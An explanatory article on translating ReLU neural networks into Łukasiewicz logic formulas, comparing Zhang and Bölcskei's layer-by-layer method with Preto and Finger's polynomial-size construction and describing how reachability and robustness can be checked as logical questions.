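Zhang and Bölcskei avoid regions by following the network's layers. They start from a network with inputs and output between 0 and 1, and proceed in three steps:

1. Replace every ReLU unit by clipped units. If the unit's input t never exceeds B, then ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + … + σ(t − ⌊B⌋).
2. Find a formula for each clipped unit with the rule above, or with its versions for rational and real weights.
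3. Substitute the formulas for one layer into the formulas for the next.

For the tent map this gives (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), which contains x four times. Each further application of the map replaces every x with the whole formula, so the formula for T^s, the map applied s times, has length 4^s. Zhang and Bölcskei compare this with an older method for functions of one variable, which writes the function in min-max form and translates each clipped literal. That method gives a formula of length at least order 8^s.

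If Zhang and Bölcskei start from a network for T^s with one hidden layer, the length of their formula grows like 2^(2^(s+1)). Much of the difference from the deep network comes from the rule in step 2, although they present it as a logical advantage of depth. The output of the shallow network is a1 − a2 + a3 − …, where the clipped units satisfy a1 ≥ a2 ≥ a3 ≥ …. Every partial sum therefore lies between 0 and 1, so the output can be written as ((a1 ⊙ ¬a2) ⊕ a3) ⊙ …, which contains each unit only once. With a shorter known translation for the individual units, which Zhang and Bölcskei use for the older method, the total length is of order 8^s, so the deep network still has an advantage, but a far smaller one.

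They also generated random formulas of length 4 to 14, 500 for each length, built a network from each one and translated it back. The recovered formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals, whereas the older methods gave longer ones. This shows that the translation preserves structure already in the network. It is weaker evidence that a trained network contains a short formula, because trained networks are not built from formulas.

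The translation can become very large because substitution copies whole formulas and step 1 may create a huge number of units. In a chain of ten units that each multiply their input by 10, the last output can reach 10^10, so the last unit alone needs about ten billion clipped copies.

### A translation of polynomial size

Preto and Finger (2026), who call such translations "logical twins", solve both problems. They divide a ReLU unit's output by an upper limit M and multiply the corresponding weights in the next layer by M, instead of splitting the unit into copies. The inputs to each layer then lie between 0 and 1, which makes M easy to compute. It is the unit's bias plus the sum of its positive weights, or 0 if that total is negative. If M is below 1, no rescaling is necessary.

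Their example has two inputs and two hidden units.

| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | u1 = ReLU(4x1/3 − x2) | u2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1/2) | σ(u1 + u2 + 1/2) |
| Limit M | 4/3 | 3/2 | |
| Rescaled | t1 = σ(x1 − 3x2/4) | t2 = σ(2x1/3 − 2x2/3 + 1/3) | σ(4t1/3 + 3t2/2 + 1/2) |

At (1/8, 1/2), the original hidden units give 0 and 1/8, and the rescaled ones give 0 and 1/12. The output is 5/8 in both cases. Zhang and Bölcskei's method would need four hidden units for this network, since each limit lies between 1 and 2.

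In a deeper layer, M may be larger than any value the unit actually reaches, because the calculation treats the unit's inputs as independent. Any upper limit works, since the next layer undoes the division exactly. The calculation therefore takes little compute, whereas finding the true maximum of a unit deep inside a network is NP-hard.

To avoid copying formulas, Preto and Finger give each unit a new variable H and add the linking formula H ↔ φ, where φ represents the unit. Further equivalences connect H to the input variables of the next layer. For the repeated tent map, a simplified version of this idea is

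H1 ↔ (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x),

H2 ↔ (H1 ⊕ H1) ⊙ ¬(H1 ⊙ H1),

and so on up to H20. These 20 formulas contain 100 occurrences of variables and define T^20. Substituting them into each other would give a single formula with 4^20 occurrences, or about 1.1 trillion.

The total size stays polynomial because the rescaled network has as many units as the original, each unit's representation is polynomial in the number of digits of its weights, and each link adds only a few symbols. In their proof, Preto and Finger also count the arithmetic operations per unit, but this alone would not be enough, since repeated multiplication can produce very long numbers. The numbers stay short here because the product of all the denominators in the network so far is a common denominator for the limits, and it has no more digits than those denominators combined. In the chain of ten units, the largest limit is 10^10, which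 takes 34 binary digits instead of ten billion units.

### How the three translations performed

Preto and Finger tested all three approaches on random networks with one output, where each hidden layer had as many units as the network had inputs. For the neuron-by-neuron approach, they used their own version of Zhang and Bölcskei's method, which replaces substitution with linking variables. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the long formulas that substitution produces.

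| Networks | Hidden layers | Units per hidden layer | Translations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 5 | 1 to 7 | all three |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1 to 20 | neuron by neuron, and polynomial-size |
| 10,000, in two batches | 10 | 1 to 50 | polynomial-size |

On the 700 small networks, the neuron-by-neuron translation was much faster than the region-based one but produced larger formulas. Three of the 700 region lists lacked the lattice property, but neither the neuron-by-neuron translation nor the polynomial-size one depends on it.

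The polynomial-size translation was faster than the neuron-by-neuron one and produced smaller formulas. This advantage was clear in the second batch, where the number of clipped units in the neuron-by-neuron method rose sharply with width. For the largest networks, with 500 hidden units, the polynomial-size translation took less than five seconds on average. Changing the range of the weights affected neither its running time nor the size of its formulas. The paper plots the other averages as curves without giving the numbers.

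The region-based method may have produced smaller formulas partly because the networks had random weights, which probably make many of them constant on most of the input box. None of the networks were trained, and the largest had only about 25,500 weights and biases. The software rounds the weights to fractions of limited size, so the exactness theorem applies to the rounded network. How closely that network matches the original depends on the rounding error.

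### What the compact translation gives up

The function T^20 needs at least 524,288 terms in max-min form, yet the linked formulas for it fit on a page. The lower bound doesn't apply to the linked formulas because they keep the network's layers and use intermediate variables for the units' outputs, instead of writing the function as a max-min form of the inputs.

Suppose a classifier predicts the positive class where T^20 exceeds 1/2. Each term of the max-min form gives one of the 524,288 intervals that make up the positive region. The linked formulas do not list these intervals. Finding even one requires solving for H19, then H18, and so on back to x, and each step has two solutions. For a general network, recovering all the polyhedra requires eliminating the intermediate variables, which can again take exponential time and space.

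Preto and Finger acknowledge that region lists and max-min forms are harder to build than the compact version and can be much longer, but they suggest that these forms may allow interpretations that the compact version doesn't.

Keeping the layers also helps in studying when two networks compute the same function. For this purpose, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, store a formula at each unit in a layered graph. For instance, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are equal everywhere, although the first has two hidden layers and the second has one. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, apart from degenerate cases, two networks with integer weights agree on the unit cube exactly when the axioms of the logic can transform one network's formula into the other's. Versions of the theorem with additional axioms cover rational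 and real weights. When the networks agree, a finite derivation exists, but it may be long or hard to find.

### Verification as a logical question

In *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, Preto and Finger describe how to express two properties of a network with one output f. They assume that ⟨φ, Φ⟩ represents f and that the network gives a positive answer when f is at least 1/2.

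Reachability asks whether any input gives an output of at least some fraction a/b. Let c be a variable that a side condition fixes at 1/b, and let ac stand for a copies of c joined by ⊕. The answer is yes exactly when some valuation satisfies Φ, the condition on c, and

ac → φ.

To check whether h/2 can reach 3/4, one fixes c at 1/4 and adds the formula c ⊕ c ⊕ c → φ. A valuation with y = (1, 0.75) satisfies all the formulas and identifies the input at which h/2 reaches 3/4.

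Robustness, as they define it, means that a confident positive answer stays positive when each input changes by a small amount. If f is at least a/b, where a/b is 1/2 or more, then f must still be at least 1/2 after every input has moved by up to ε. This becomes an entailment, which holds if every valuation that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion:

1. The premises include two copies of the network's representation, one for the original input and one for the changed input.
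2. For each input xi, a variable pi holds the size of the change, and a premise keeps pi at or below ε.
3. Another premise makes the changed input either xi ⊕ pi or xi ⊙ ¬pi, which add or subtract pi without leaving the range from 0 to 1.
4. The last premise makes the original output at least a/b, and the conclusion is that the changed output is at least 1/2.

For h/2 and a/b = 3/4, the entailment holds for ε up to 1/8. No piece can fall by more than 2ε when both inputs move by ε, so the output stays at or above 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The entailment fails for ε = 0.2, because moving y from (1, 0.75) to (0.8, 0.95) lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.35.

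This property covers all inputs, whereas a robustness certificate for an image covers only the inputs near that image. It is therefore a stronger guarantee, but a network that is robust on realistic inputs may fail to satisfy it because of inputs that never occur.

In *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* (2023), Preto and Finger applied both methods to a trained network that predicts whether it will rain the next day in Australia. With Manyà, they also tested existing solvers for the logic on questions about neural networks, using translations based on regions and max-min forms. The paper on the polynomial-size construction reports how long the translation takes and how large it is, but includes no solver runs on the results.

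A short formula can still be hard to decide. Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, and checking whether a formula always has the value 1 is coNP-complete. The compact translation takes only polynomial time, so a fast method for deciding reachability from it would make verifying ReLU networks fast too, and that problem is NP-complete. A solver still has to handle units that can each be on or off, and 500 units have 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) possible patterns. It may rule out most of them early, as branch-and-bound verifiers do, but the short formula doesn't guarantee this.

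With a max-min form, most of the computation goes into building the formula, and deciding reachability is easy afterwards. The compact translation leaves most of the computation to the solver. This makes sense if the solver prunes well, especially for networks whose region lists are too large to fit in memory. Neither of Preto and Finger's 2026 papers compares a logic solver with a general verifier such as α,β-CROWN, so it is unclear whether the logic-based approach is competitive in practice.
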